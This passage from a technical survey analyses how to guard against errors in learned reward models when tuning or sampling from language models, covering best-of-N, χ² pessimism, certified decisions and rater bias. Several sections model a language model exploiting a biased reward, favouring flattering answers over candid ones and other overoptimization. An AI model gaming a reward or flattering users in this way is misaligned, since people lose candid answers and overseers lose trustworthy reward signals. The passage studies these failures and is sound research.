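No failure probability appears in this argument, which takes ε² as given. δ matters only if someone has to bound ε² from data.

### Why best-of-N gets worse

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) studies how to choose an answer when the reference language model and the reward model are both fixed. An algorithm may draw answers from the language model and look up each answer's probability and score, but it never observes a true reward.

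They first proved a limit on every such algorithm. For any coverage level C\* of at least 16 that the reference model allows, there are a true reward, a reward model with mean squared error ε² and a policy with coverage ratio at most C\* such that the algorithm loses at least

$$\frac14\sqrt{C^*\varepsilon^2}$$

compared with that policy. With C\* = 100 and ε = 0.02, the loss is at least 0.05. Drawing more answers doesn't help, because the obstacle is the reward model's error. The χ² bound above is 0.4 in this case, so the two differ only by a factor of eight.

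Best-of-N sampling returns the highest-scoring of N answers and needs a large N to find good ones. But it can be up to N times as likely as the reference model to return a particular answer, so its coverage ratio can be as large as N and its error as large as √(Nε²). For rewards between 0 and 1, Huang, Block and colleagues bound its loss by C\*/N + √(Nε²), up to constants and logarithms, once N is somewhat larger than C\*. The table uses C\* = 10 and ε = 0.01.

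| N | C\*/N | √(Nε²) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 159 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Past about 159 answers, the added risk of picking an overrated answer outweighs the better chance of finding a good one. This threshold grows like (C\*/ε)^(2/3) and can vary by prompt.

Even at the ideal N, the bound is of order (C\*ε²)^(1/3), compared with (C\*ε²)^(1/2) for the lower limit. Huang, Block and colleagues proved that best-of-N cannot avoid this slower rate, since for every N there is a problem with a small C\* on which it loses on the order of ε^(2/3), up to logarithms. If the reward model's error falls to an eighth, that loss falls only to a quarter. The rate is slower because N alone controls both how widely the method searches and how far it can stray from the reference model.

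Best-of-N does better when the maximum ratio for π\* is close to the average ratio. Its loss then matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors if N is slightly above the maximum ratio.

### Separating search from caution

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, has one parameter for each role. It aims to sample from the policy that maximizes the χ²-regularized reward, which has the form

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,w(y), \qquad w(y) = \max\left\{\frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta},\,0\right\}$$

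where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw N answers from the reference model, score them, and find the λ for which the average of w over these answers is 1.
2. Go through a set of N sampled answers in order, accepting each one with probability w(y)/M, where M is the value of w at the highest possible score.
3. Return the first accepted answer. If there is none, return one more draw from the reference model.

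This is rejection sampling. Answers come from the reference model, and the acceptance probabilities change their proportions to those of π_β.

For example, suppose the reference model's answers have only three possible scores and β = 0.05. The last column shows the policy that a KL penalty with the same β would produce, which is the reference probabilities multiplied by exp(r̂/β) and rescaled to sum to 1.

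| Score | Reference model | χ² penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 32% | 0.3% |
| 0.8 | 9% | 57% | 14% |
| 1.0 | 1% | 10% | 86% |

If the reward model is wrong to score the rare answers 1.0, the KL policy gives those answers most of the time, and best-of-N with a large N would give them nearly always. The χ² policy gives them 10% of the time. For rewards up to R_max, a χ² penalty multiplies an answer's probability by at most 1 + R_max/β, which is 21 here. With a KL penalty, the factor can approach exp(R_max/β), or about 485 million.

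The smaller factor also reduces computation. In the example, λ is 0.482 and M is about 10, so the algorithm accepts about one draw in ten. In general, a sample size N of order R_max/β, up to logarithmic factors, is enough. A larger N brings the output closer to π_β instead of pushing it toward the highest score, so for a fixed β the guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows.

The theorem sets β to order √(ε²/C\*), which is about 0.003 for C\* = 10 and ε = 0.01. The loss is then at most of order √(C\*ε²), which matches the lower limit up to constants. Huang, Block and colleagues say that both ε and C\* may be unknown. Developers can estimate a reward model's average error by checking a sample of answers, but the theorem uses the error on the prompt at hand. C\* depends on a better policy that developers don't yet have.

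By the three-term bound above, setting β wrong by a factor of two raises the guarantee by only an eighth, while a factor of ten triples it. Setting β = ε doesn't require knowing C\*, but the bound then grows in proportion to C\* instead of √C\*. The best β depends on C\* because the penalty is linear in C^π, unlike in the LCB algorithm for bandits, where the best setting does not depend on C\*. Subtracting √(C^π ε²) instead would give the bound 2√(C\*ε²) against every policy at once, though it would still require knowing ε.

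### Tests on mathematics and chemistry problems

Huang, Block and colleagues compared Best-of-N with InferenceTimePessimism on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MATH (harder mathematics) and the college mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU. They generated about 20,000 answers per prompt and resampled from them, giving each method a budget of 8,192 answers. InferenceTimePessimism used the β that turned out best. The table shows the percentage change in GSM8K accuracy relative to the language model alone, with the reward models in order of size.

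| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini, pessimism | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-N | Mistral-7B, pessimism | Mistral-7B, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 0.9 | −5.6 | 4.2 | −12.1 |
| GEMMA-RM | 5.6 | 4.1 | 25.4 | 22.5 |
| LLAMA-RM | 12.0 | 12.1 | 57.3 | 58.3 |
| ARMO-RM | 12.4 | 13.1 | 53.2 | 63.7 |

Standard errors are about 1 point for Phi-3-Mini and 2 points for Mistral-7B. With the weakest reward model, both language models performed worse with best-of-N than without it, and pessimism prevented this. On MATH with that reward model, best-of-N lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy by 20%, while pessimism raised it by 10%.

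With ARMO-RM, pessimism lowered Mistral-7B's GSM8K score by about ten points, even though β was tuned with hindsight and N was fixed. On the one GSM8K prompt that Huang, Block and colleagues examined in detail, ARMO-RM gave its highest scores to correct answers, so a large N posed little risk for best-of-N. A guarantee based on mean squared error cannot reflect this, because it must also hold when the reward model's errors favor wrong answers.

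When N was also tuned, the two methods performed similarly, as the theory predicts for tasks with right and wrong answers. The best policy for such tasks can be the reference model restricted to correct answers. This restriction multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so the policy's average and maximum coverage ratios are equal.

Several values of β reduced overoptimization compared with best-of-N, but eliminating it usually required tuning β. A preliminary test on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model judges open-ended answers, was too noisy to tell the methods apart.

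### A training method with the same penalty

χPO, the method of Huang, Zhan and colleagues, applies the penalty during training. In DPO, the reward that a policy implies for an answer is β log(π/π_ref), up to a constant for each prompt. χPO replaces this expression with

$$\beta\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

and, like DPO, fits the policy so that these implied rewards make the recorded preferences most probable. It also clips the reward gaps to a fixed range.

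The new expression corresponds to a sum of a χ² and a KL penalty. The χ² term provides the pessimism. The KL term is included because a χ² penalty alone can reduce an answer's probability to exactly zero, and one cannot tell from a zero how low the reward was.

With n comparisons, a class Π of candidate policies and a suitable β, χPO's loss against π\* is at most of order

$$V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^*\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

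with probability at least 1−δ, where V_max limits the gaps between implied rewards. The theorem assumes that Π contains the best policy under the mixed penalty. Here δ enters only through the bound on the reward error. With a million candidate policies, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the bound by 11%. The suitable β again depends on C\*. Huang, Zhan and colleagues show that for classes of policies derived from reward models, a single β achieves this rate against all policies, but they know of no way to find it from data.

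They illustrate the difference from DPO with four possible answers. The reference model gives answer 0 half the time, answers 1 and 2 with probability 1/(2n) each, and answer 3 the rest of the time. Answer 0 has reward 1/2, either answer 1 or answer 2 has reward 1, and the other two have reward 0. With n = 100 comparisons, there is about a 13% chance that neither answer 1 nor answer 2 appears in the data, and then the fit can assign the high reward to the wrong one.

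If that happens and β = 0.1, DPO's policy gives the wrong answer 60% of the time and loses 0.30 compared with always giving answer 0. χPO's policy gives the wrong answer 3% of the time and loses 0.03. Raising β to 0.22 reduces DPO's loss to 0.08 in this example, but Huang, Zhan and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to show that no choice of β fixes this problem for DPO in general.

### Faster rates against a regularized target

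Other theorists keep the KL penalty but measure loss on the regularized objective, which is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. A policy's loss is how far it falls short of the policy that maximizes this objective. This loss can shrink like 1/n instead of 1/√n.

The reason is that the regularized objective is curved near its optimum, so the loss there is proportional to the squared error in the estimated rewards, which shrinks like 1/n. Suppose the reference model gives each of two equally good answers half the time, and β = 0.1. If the estimated gap between their rewards is off by 0.04, the learned policy shifts slightly toward one answer and loses about 0.002 on the regularized objective. Halving the error to 0.02 reduces the loss to about 0.0005. Without regularization, the learner always picks one answer, and its possible loss is proportional to the error itself.

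*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) showed that pessimism achieves this rate even when the data cover only the regularized optimum. Its algorithm, KL-PCB, subtracts a penalty from each estimated reward before applying the usual exponential formula. The loss is at most 1/β times the mean squared reward error under an intermediate policy, which is optimal for some blend of the estimated and true rewards. In general, any blend is possible, so the data would have to cover every such policy. But if the penalty makes every estimate too low, moving the blend toward the true rewards shifts probability toward the answers with the largest errors. The mean squared error is therefore largest at the regularized optimum, so covering that policy is enough.

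Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, worked out when the fast rate applies. With S prompts, A answers and C\* now the maximum ratio for the regularized optimum, the loss of KL-PCB is at most

$$\frac{SAC^*}{\beta n}\ \text{ if } \beta \ge \sqrt{\frac{SAC^*}{n}}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{SAC^*}{n}}\ \text{ otherwise}$$

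up to logarithms, and they proved matching lower bounds in both cases. If SAC\* is 100 and n is a million, the threshold is β = 0.01. At β = 0.1 the rate is 0.001, and below the threshold it is 0.01.

These results don't contradict the √(C\*/N) lower bound for ordinary bandits, because approaching the regularized optimum is easier than maximizing plain reward. If one of the two answers is better by 0.2, the regularized optimum at β = 0.1 still gives the worse one 12% of the time, a loss of 0.024 in plain reward however much data there is. Guaranteeing a plain-reward loss of at most x requires a β of order x, and the number of records needed then grows like 1/x² again, apart from logarithms.

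The same accounting explains a more surprising result by Zhao and colleagues, who proved that for χ² and other penalties with enough curvature, the fast rate needs neither pessimism nor any coverage condition. In their simulations, poorer coverage raised the loss under a KL penalty but made little difference under χ² with enough data. But the dependence on coverage has only moved into the target, which can fall short of π\* in plain reward by β(C\* − 1)/2, where C\* is again the average ratio. The remaining loss is of order ε²/β, and choosing β to balance the two terms again gives a total loss of order √(C\*ε²).

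With a KL penalty, the 1/n rate is also possible without explicit pessimism, but with larger bounds or stronger assumptions. For single decisions, Ji and colleagues cite a bound that contains a factor of exp(1/β), or about 22,000 at β = 0.1. For sequences of decisions, *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) reports that adding pessimism removes an exponential dependence on the regularization parameter and the horizon. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) obtains the 1/n rate without pessimism in two-player zero-sum games, under a stronger coverage condition. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) leaves open whether pessimism is necessary at large temperatures, where regularization is strong.

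Collecting new comparisons changes the problem more than any of these penalties does. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun et al., 2026) compares learning from comparisons of the original model's answers with repeatedly collecting comparisons of the current model's answers. To get within x of the regularized optimum, the first approach needs on the order of C/x² comparisons in the worst case, where C measures coverage. The second needs about C log(1/x), because each round's answers cover the optimum better than the previous round's.

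Staying near a fixed reference model can also fail for reasons unrelated to reward errors. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analyzed REINFORCE, a basic training algorithm, with the true reward and exact gradients. In their example, the starting model gives an optimal answer at least a sixth of the time. During training, that probability can become exponentially small even as the average reward rises, and a KL penalty toward the starting model doesn't prevent this. Repeatedly resetting the reference to the latest policy helps. But with a learned reward, resets would weaken the argument for pessimism, because a policy close to the new reference may be far from the answers on which the reward model was accurate.

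### Penalties from a distribution over rewards

The penalties so far apply to whole policies. The formula of Hahami and colleagues from the previous section instead lowers the score of each answer according to a probability distribution for its reward. With τ set to the KL weight β, a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ gives a score of m − σ²/(2β), and nobody has to choose a confidence level.

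The formula still implies a confidence level for each answer, and that level rises with the answer's uncertainty. At β = 0.1, an answer with σ = 0.1 loses 0.05, or half a standard deviation, which corresponds to a one-sided confidence level of 69%. An answer with σ = 0.5 loses 1.25, or 2.5 standard deviations, for a level of 99.4%.

By contrast, choosing a robustness radius amounts to choosing a confidence level when rewards are normally distributed. Suppose an adversary may choose any reward distribution within a KL divergence of ρ, the radius, from the original. The lowest possible mean is then m − σ√(2ρ), a fixed number of standard deviations below m. A radius of 1.35 gives the same bound as a one-sided 95% confidence level.

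Uncertainty counts against an answer because of the decision to guard against a worst case, not because of the distribution alone. Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian rule that averages exp(r/β) over the possible rewards. For a normal distribution with mean m and variance σ², this rule gives m + σ²/(2β), so uncertainty becomes a bonus even though the distribution and β are the same.

Errors in σ also have a large effect. If a reward model outputs half the true σ, the penalty is a quarter of what it should be. Ordinary reward models don't output σ. Hahami and colleagues suggest a Bayesian final layer, which produces a normal distribution for each answer, and training on graded preferences, since the usual labels treat a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same. Even so, the formula needs an accurate σ for every answer, including those the reference model almost never gives,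 whereas the χ² bound needs only the average error over the reference model's answers.

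## Whether a confidence level is a principled setting for a learned reward

A confidence level is attractive because, unlike a tuned penalty, it comes with a guarantee. When the clinic runs the LCB algorithm with δ = 0.05, it gets an action and a lower bound on that action's value, and the true value falls below the bound with probability at most 5%. Several recent results show when this kind of guarantee is a good basis for decisions, and they are the best argument for setting pessimism this way.

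### Decisions with certificates

Andrews and Chen (2025), in *Certified Decisions*, consider an analyst who studies some data and then reports an action â and a number R, which is an upper bound on the loss L that the action will cause. They call the pair a *certified decision* if, whatever the true parameters θ are,

$$P\left(L(\hat a,\theta)\le R\right)\ge 1-\delta$$

One way to produce such a pair is to build a confidence set for θ, choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss over the set, and report that worst case as R. If the loss is the reward an action fails to earn and the set consists of a separate interval for each arm, this is the LCB algorithm.

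The main theorem shows that for any certified decision, there is a confidence set whose minimax action has a bound at least as tight, up to an arbitrarily small slack, so no other method is needed. The proof uses the set of all θ for which L(â, θ) ≤ R, where â is the certified decision and R is its bound. By the certificate's guarantee, this set contains the true θ with probability at least 1−δ, so it is a confidence set. Choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss over this set can only tighten the bound.

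The theorem rules out some common procedures, such as picking the arm with the highest average and then reporting that arm's own lower confidence bound. In the earlier example with 900 pulls of arm A and 4 of arm B, this procedure gives a lower bound of 0.01 on the reward, while the LCB algorithm gives 0.55 from the same intervals.

But as Andrews and Chen point out, the theorem gives no reason to prefer one confidence set over another. Even the highest-average rule is a certified decision if the analyst gives every arm an interval of the same width, wide enough for the worst-estimated arm. Its guarantee is weak, however, when one arm has little data.

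Andrews and Chen also connect δ to average losses. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, the clinic has a fallback with a known loss C, and it follows the analyst's advice only if R ≤ C. Then its expected loss is at most

$$C+\delta(1-C)$$

because the advice is no worse than the fallback when the promise holds, and costs at most 1 when it fails. With C = 0.4 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.43. A clinic that would accept an increase of only 0.01 needs δ = 0.01/0.6, or about 0.017. This is the clearest account of where a value of δ could come from, but it covers only the risk of taking advice. The bound would hold even if the analyst's certificates ignored the data, so it says nothing about how much the clinic stands to gain.

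One of Andrews and Chen's applications uses rewards learned from human comparisons. Arena is a website where people compare answers from two language models, and it fits Bradley-Terry scores to their votes. Andrews and Chen use these scores to ask which model a service should send its queries to. On the scores of August 24, 2026, which covered 394 models, every method they tried chose Claude Fable, and the guaranteed scores differed by at most 4 points. When they considered only non-proprietary models and subtracted a penalty for price, GLM 5.3 had the highest estimate but a large standard error, and Mimo 2.5 had the highest lower bound. These guarantees concern how well a model does with Arena voters and don't establish that voters choose the better answer.

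### Guarantees about a single case

A clinic may care less about a treatment's average outcome than about what happens to the next patient. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) studies a decision maker who wants the highest ν such that the outcome is worth at least ν with probability 1−δ. In finance, this ν is called the value at risk.

They proved a result similar to the one for certificates. The best policy for this goal can always be rewritten so that it first constructs a set that contains the patient's true condition with probability 1−δ, then chooses the treatment with the best worst case over that set. For someone who wants the best average outcome, the right input is instead a calibrated probability, meaning that events forecast at 80% happen 80% of the time.

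Suppose a clinic must choose between drug X, which works completely for 93% of patients (a value of 1) and not at all for the rest (a value of 0), and drug Y, which always gives a value of 0.5. X has the higher average value, 0.93. At δ = 0.05, the guaranteed value of X is 0, so the clinic chooses Y. At δ = 0.10, it is 1, so the clinic chooses X. In this theory, δ describes the decision maker's attitude toward bad outcomes, and Kiyani and colleagues take it as given.

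### The least pessimistic estimate

In *From Data to Decisions*, Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017) define disappointment as the event that a decision turns out worse than predicted. If the prediction is a sample average, the probability of disappointment is about one half, regardless of the number of records. They look for the least pessimistic prediction whose probability of disappointment falls at least as fast as e^(−rN) with N records, whatever distribution generated the data.

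The problem's only solution is the worst-case average among all distributions within a relative entropy of r from the observed frequencies. Any other continuous function of those frequencies that gives a higher estimate on even one dataset violates the requirement. This result is much sharper than minimax optimality up to constants because it identifies one exact rule.

The user must still choose the rate r, however, and a fixed r behaves differently from a fixed confidence level. For small r the penalty is about σ√(2r), where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.01, the penalty is about 0.07 for every N, while e^(−rN) falls from about 5 in 100,000 at N = 1,000 to less than 10⁻⁴³ at N = 10,000. A user who accepts a 5% chance of disappointment would let r shrink like 1/N, which restores the usual penalty of order σ/√N, but the theorem does not cover that case.

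*Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2025) extends the result to sequences of decisions. Its estimate works with a single trajectory of states and actions from an unknown behavior policy, though computing it exactly is intractable in general. The paper also summarizes results for other rates of decrease in disappointment, which *Learning and Decision-Making with Data* (2021) derived for single decisions. If disappointment may fall more slowly than exponentially, the best rule subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation, much like a Bernstein penalty. If it must fall faster, the best rule assumes the worst possible outcome. Even the form of the optimal penalty therefore depends on how fast the user requires disappointment to fall.

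### Axioms for choosing the best worst case

Decision theorists have defended worst-case reasoning using axioms about preferences rather than statistics. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved that anyone who satisfies a particular set of these axioms behaves as if they ranked options by their lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions. The distinctive axiom is aversion to uncertainty. Suppose one drug works only if a hypothesis is true, another works only if it is false, and a doctor is indifferent between them. The axiom says that the doctor finds a mixture that gives half the benefit either way at least as good as either drug alone.

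The axioms of maxmin expected utility support choosing the best worst case over a set of distributions, and a confidence set can serve as that set. But the axioms don't fix its size. They allow a 99.9% confidence set, and they also allow a set with only one distribution, which gives ordinary maximization of expected utility with no pessimism. The set comes from the person's preferences, and no axiom requires it to contain the true distribution with any particular frequency.

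Andrews and Chen combine the two attitudes in a decision maker who gives some weight to the worst case and the rest to personal beliefs. If those beliefs are more optimistic than the certificates, the best response is either never to follow the analyst or to use a compromise between "adopt if R ≤ C" and the Bayesian rule. The compromise depends on the weight, which again does not come from any dataset.

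### The costs implied by δ

For a single new treatment, one can work out roughly what a confidence level implies about losses. Suppose the clinic has a normally distributed estimate of how much better the new treatment is than the old one. Andrews and Chen show that the optimal certified decision at δ = 0.05 is to adopt the new treatment if the estimate is at least 1.64 standard errors above zero, as in an ordinary one-sided test. If all effect sizes were equally plausible beforehand, this means adopting the treatment only when it has at most a 5% chance of being worse.

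Now suppose the treatment brings a gain G if it is better and a loss D if it is worse. Adopting it has a positive expected benefit whenever the chance that it is worse is below G/(G+D). For this threshold to equal δ, the costs must satisfy

$$\frac{D}{G}=\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$$

A 95% confidence level is thus right for a clinic that counts harm 19 times as heavily as benefit, and a 99% level for one that counts it 99 times as heavily. Either weighting could be reasonable, but the records don't determine which to use. The theorems usually set δ = 1/N, which theorists never meant as a weighting of harm against benefit. Read that way, it would make the ratio N − 1, so a clinic with 10,000 records would count harm 9,999 times as heavily as benefit, and the ratio would grow as the clinic added records, even if nothing about its patients changed.

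The confidence level can also have no effect on the decision. As an earlier section showed, a clinic that minimizes its worst-case regret between two treatments ignores the widths of the intervals, so it makes the same decision at every confidence level.

None of this is a reason to avoid confidence levels, because any rule for acting under uncertainty needs some view of how bad different mistakes would be, and a clinic that has thought about this can translate its view into δ. Using a confidence level for a learned reward raises a more serious problem.

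### Errors that more labels do not remove

All these guarantees concern the quantity that the data measure. If people judge answers with a consistent bias, the data measure their biased judgments. Let r̃(a) be the average rating that answer a would get from unlimited labels, let r(a) be its true value, and let e(a) be the size of the difference. The confidence intervals say only that r̂(a) is within b(a) of r̃(a). The proof for bandits then becomes

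$$\begin{aligned}
r(a^*) &\le \tilde r(a^*)+e(a^*)\\
&\le \left[\hat r(a^*)-b(a^*)\right]+2b(a^*)+e(a^*)\\
&\le \left[\hat r(\hat a)-b(\hat a)\right]+2b(a^*)+e(a^*)\\
&\le \tilde r(\hat a)+2b(a^*)+e(a^*)\\
&\le r(\hat a)+2b(a^*)+e(a^*)+e(\hat a)
\end{aligned}$$

and the loss is at most 2b(a\*) + e(a\*) + e(â). The first term shrinks as labels accumulate, but the other two do not.

The last term is more troubling. Pessimism had removed the chosen arm's error from the bound, but a systematic error brings it back, and that error is likely to be large because the arm was chosen for having the highest score.

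Suppose a language model can give a flattering answer worth 0.5 or a candid one worth 0.7, and raters overrate flattery by 0.3. The average ratings then approach 0.8 for the flattering answer and 0.7 for the candid one. If both answers have the same number of labels, they receive the same penalty, so the LCB algorithm picks the one with the higher average at every δ. The table uses δ = 0.05 and assumes that the averages equal their expected values.

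| Labels per answer | Margin of error | Interval for the flattering answer | Interval for the candid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.148 | 0.652 to 0.948 | 0.552 to 0.848 |
| 1,000 | 0.047 | 0.753 to 0.847 | 0.653 to 0.747 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.785 to 0.815 | 0.685 to 0.715 |

The flattering answer's true value of 0.5 lies outside its interval in every row. More labels make the mistake more certain. If each rating is 0 or 1, the candid answer has about a 5% chance of getting the higher average by luck with 100 labels per answer, and practically no chance with 10,000.

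A stricter confidence level cannot account for the bias. Widening the margin to 0.3 would require a δ of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ with 100 labels per answer, and about 10⁻⁷⁸¹ with 10,000. Even then, the algorithm would pick the flattering answer, because both answers would receive the same penalty. It avoids this mistake only if flattering answers happen to be rare in the data. If the candid answer has 10,000 labels, the flattering one can have at most 166.

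Small biases also matter, even with fairly few labels. With two answers and δ = 0.05, a bias of 0.05 exceeds the margin of error once each answer has about 900 labels.

Rater bias does harm when it differs between answers, since adding 0.3 to every answer's score would leave the ranking unchanged. A more detailed model of the raters may not capture this difference. In the model of Liu, Lu and Sun, annotators differ only in reliability, so a liking for flattery that they all share becomes part of the fitted reward.

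### Adding an allowance for bias

The most direct remedy is to widen the penalty from b(a) to b(a) + e(a). The new lower bound is valid for the true reward, so the original proof applies and the loss is at most 2b(a\*) + 2e(a\*), which no longer depends on the chosen answer's bias. In the example with 10,000 labels per answer, the flattering answer's score falls to 0.485 and the candid answer's stays at 0.685.

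This requires the developers to know that flattery is the problem and roughly how large it is. If they know only that some answers may be off by 0.3, they must subtract 0.3 from both scores, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Subtracting the same amount from both can still keep them from replacing an answer of known value with a worse one. Suppose an existing answer is known to be worth 0.6. Neither new answer has a lower bound that high, so the developers keep the existing one. They avoid losing 0.1 by switching to the flattering answer, but they also miss the 0.1 they would have gained from the candid one.

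The theory of certified decisions permits such allowances, because it doesn't require that unlimited data reveal θ. Andrews and Chen also show how to use an allowance that nobody can estimate. Their example is a Seattle program that helped low-income families move to neighborhoods with good prospects for children. Its benefit depends on which of the recommended neighborhoods families choose. Andrews and Chen calculate the certificate for every degree to which families might concentrate in a few neighborhoods, rather than assuming one. Given where families with housing vouchers lived before, they can certify a gain at the 5% level if movers spread over at least 45% of the recommended neighborhoods, even if the movers pick the worst ones. In the experiment, families spread over at most about 35%, for which the guaranteed gain is slightly below zero.

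Developers could report a reward model's results in the same way. In the example, the flattering answer is actually better only if raters overrate it by less than 0.1 relative to the candid one. Developers cannot tell from the ratings whether this is true, but readers would at least know which assumption the choice depends on.

### Checking against trusted labels

If some labels are free of the bias, the developers can use them to measure it. In the example, about 220 trusted labels per answer bring the margin below 0.1 at δ = 0.05, which is enough to rank the two answers correctly. The developers then no longer need the 10,000 ordinary labels for this choice. With 50 kinds of answer whose biases may all differ, the same precision takes about 380 trusted labels for each kind, or 19,000 in total. A small number of trusted labels is enough only if the developers can assume that a few corrections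 fit many answers.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested a correction of this kind in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics problems, using a larger model's estimated probability that an answer was correct as the reward. They fitted a two-parameter correction to those probabilities on 1,024 labeled answers from other models and then left it fixed. They checked the reward against known solutions for 25,600 of the answers that the small model produced during training. The stated probability differed from the actual frequency of correct answers by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for a judge that used the same underlying model in the usual way. The small model's score on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as the 76.9% it reached with the answer key as the reward.

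The correction worked less well on problems that the small model usually failed, where the average stated probability was 0.28 but only 17% of the answers were correct. Training on those problems still helped. It helped somewhat less than training with the answer key, but the difference was not statistically significant. A gap of that size need not ruin training, partly because the method compares each answer with the average for the same problem, so an error that raises every answer's stated probability by the same amount cancels out. As in the derivation above, the harm comes from errors that differ between answers.

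Mathematics is a favorable case because trusted labels are easy to get. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) considers adding a miscalibration penalty to the training reward and notes that this requires knowing the correct answers, which open-ended tasks usually lack.

Trusted labels must also come from the kind of answers the reward will be used to score. The conformal guarantee of Kiyani and colleagues holds if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Optimizing against a reward breaks this condition because it favors answers with high scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calibrates conformal intervals before training and reuses them to adjust updates as the policy changes. This may well help in practice, but the original coverage level no longer automatically applies to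 the new policy's answers. Coverage can fail even if the policy stays fixed and the reward is only used to select among its answers. If 5% of answers are badly overrated, independently of one another, a set of 128 answers contains at least one of them 99.9% of the time, and a rule that picks the highest score tends to select it.

### Using several models

Reward models can disagree with each other and still share a bias, so developers who lack trusted labels can't count on different models making different mistakes. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten reward models trained on the same data, and identical except for their last layer, still gave noticeably different scores to the same answers. But if all ten had learned from raters who overrate flattery by 0.3, their scores for the flattering answer would scatter around 0.8, and the spread would not reveal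 the bias.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* points out that the errors that disagreement reveals are the ones that matter least, because averaging already suppresses them.

Several recent measurements suggest that language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used two public leaderboards, with 349 models on one and 71 on the other, and counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The overlap was substantial and was larger among more accurate models, so using better models does not by itself prevent shared errors.

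Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the same thing for models that act as judges. Among ten judges, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. The standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

for k judges with correlation ρ, which gives about 3.5 here. If the correlation stayed at 0.21, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 4.8 independent ones. An interval that treats the ten as independent should be 1.7 times as wide. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their comparisons, ignoring the shared errors made one system look significantly better when a proper analysis did not. The dependence was even stronger among the most accurate judges, including judges from different companies.

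Changing the type of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with models built to choose among fixed options. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one such model, even when explicitly warned about likely misreadings. The data were not enough to tell whether the cause was shared training, an overly literal reading of the instructions, or disagreement among the human raters, in which case some apparent errors may be flaws in the labels. Reward models can also have lasting biases of their own. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examines these biases, partly by testing whether reward models' scores follow the writing style of particular language models.

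To rely on an ensemble, developers need to know that its members make different errors on the answers the trained policy will give. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes the members share, so an ensemble does not remove the need for trusted labels.

### Staying near a trusted policy

The remaining reply is to change the policy only a little. Suppose a new policy changes a share x of the trusted policy's answers and has a recorded reward at least as high. Apart from sampling error, its true reward can be lower than the trusted policy's by at most x times the range of the biases, or 0.3x in the example. Calculating this limit requires knowing how far apart the biases can be, but not which answers raters overrate.

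But even a small change to the trusted policy can lower its true average reward. Suppose the trusted policy gives the flattering and candid answers equally often, so its true average is 0.6. The table shows the policies that maximize recorded reward with a KL penalty of weight β.

| β | Share of flattering answers | Recorded reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change allowed | 50% | 0.750 | 0.600 |
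| 1 | 52% | 0.752 | 0.595 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 0.773 | 0.554 |
| 0 | 100% | 0.800 | 0.500 |

Every increase in recorded reward lowers the true reward, and the original policy is the best in the table. A large β limits the damage, but it would limit the improvement just as much if the recorded rewards were right. The developers can't tell from the ratings whether they are right. The χ² penalty of the previous section allows for systematic error, since its ε² is the reward model's error against the true reward, but measuring ε² also requires trusted labels.
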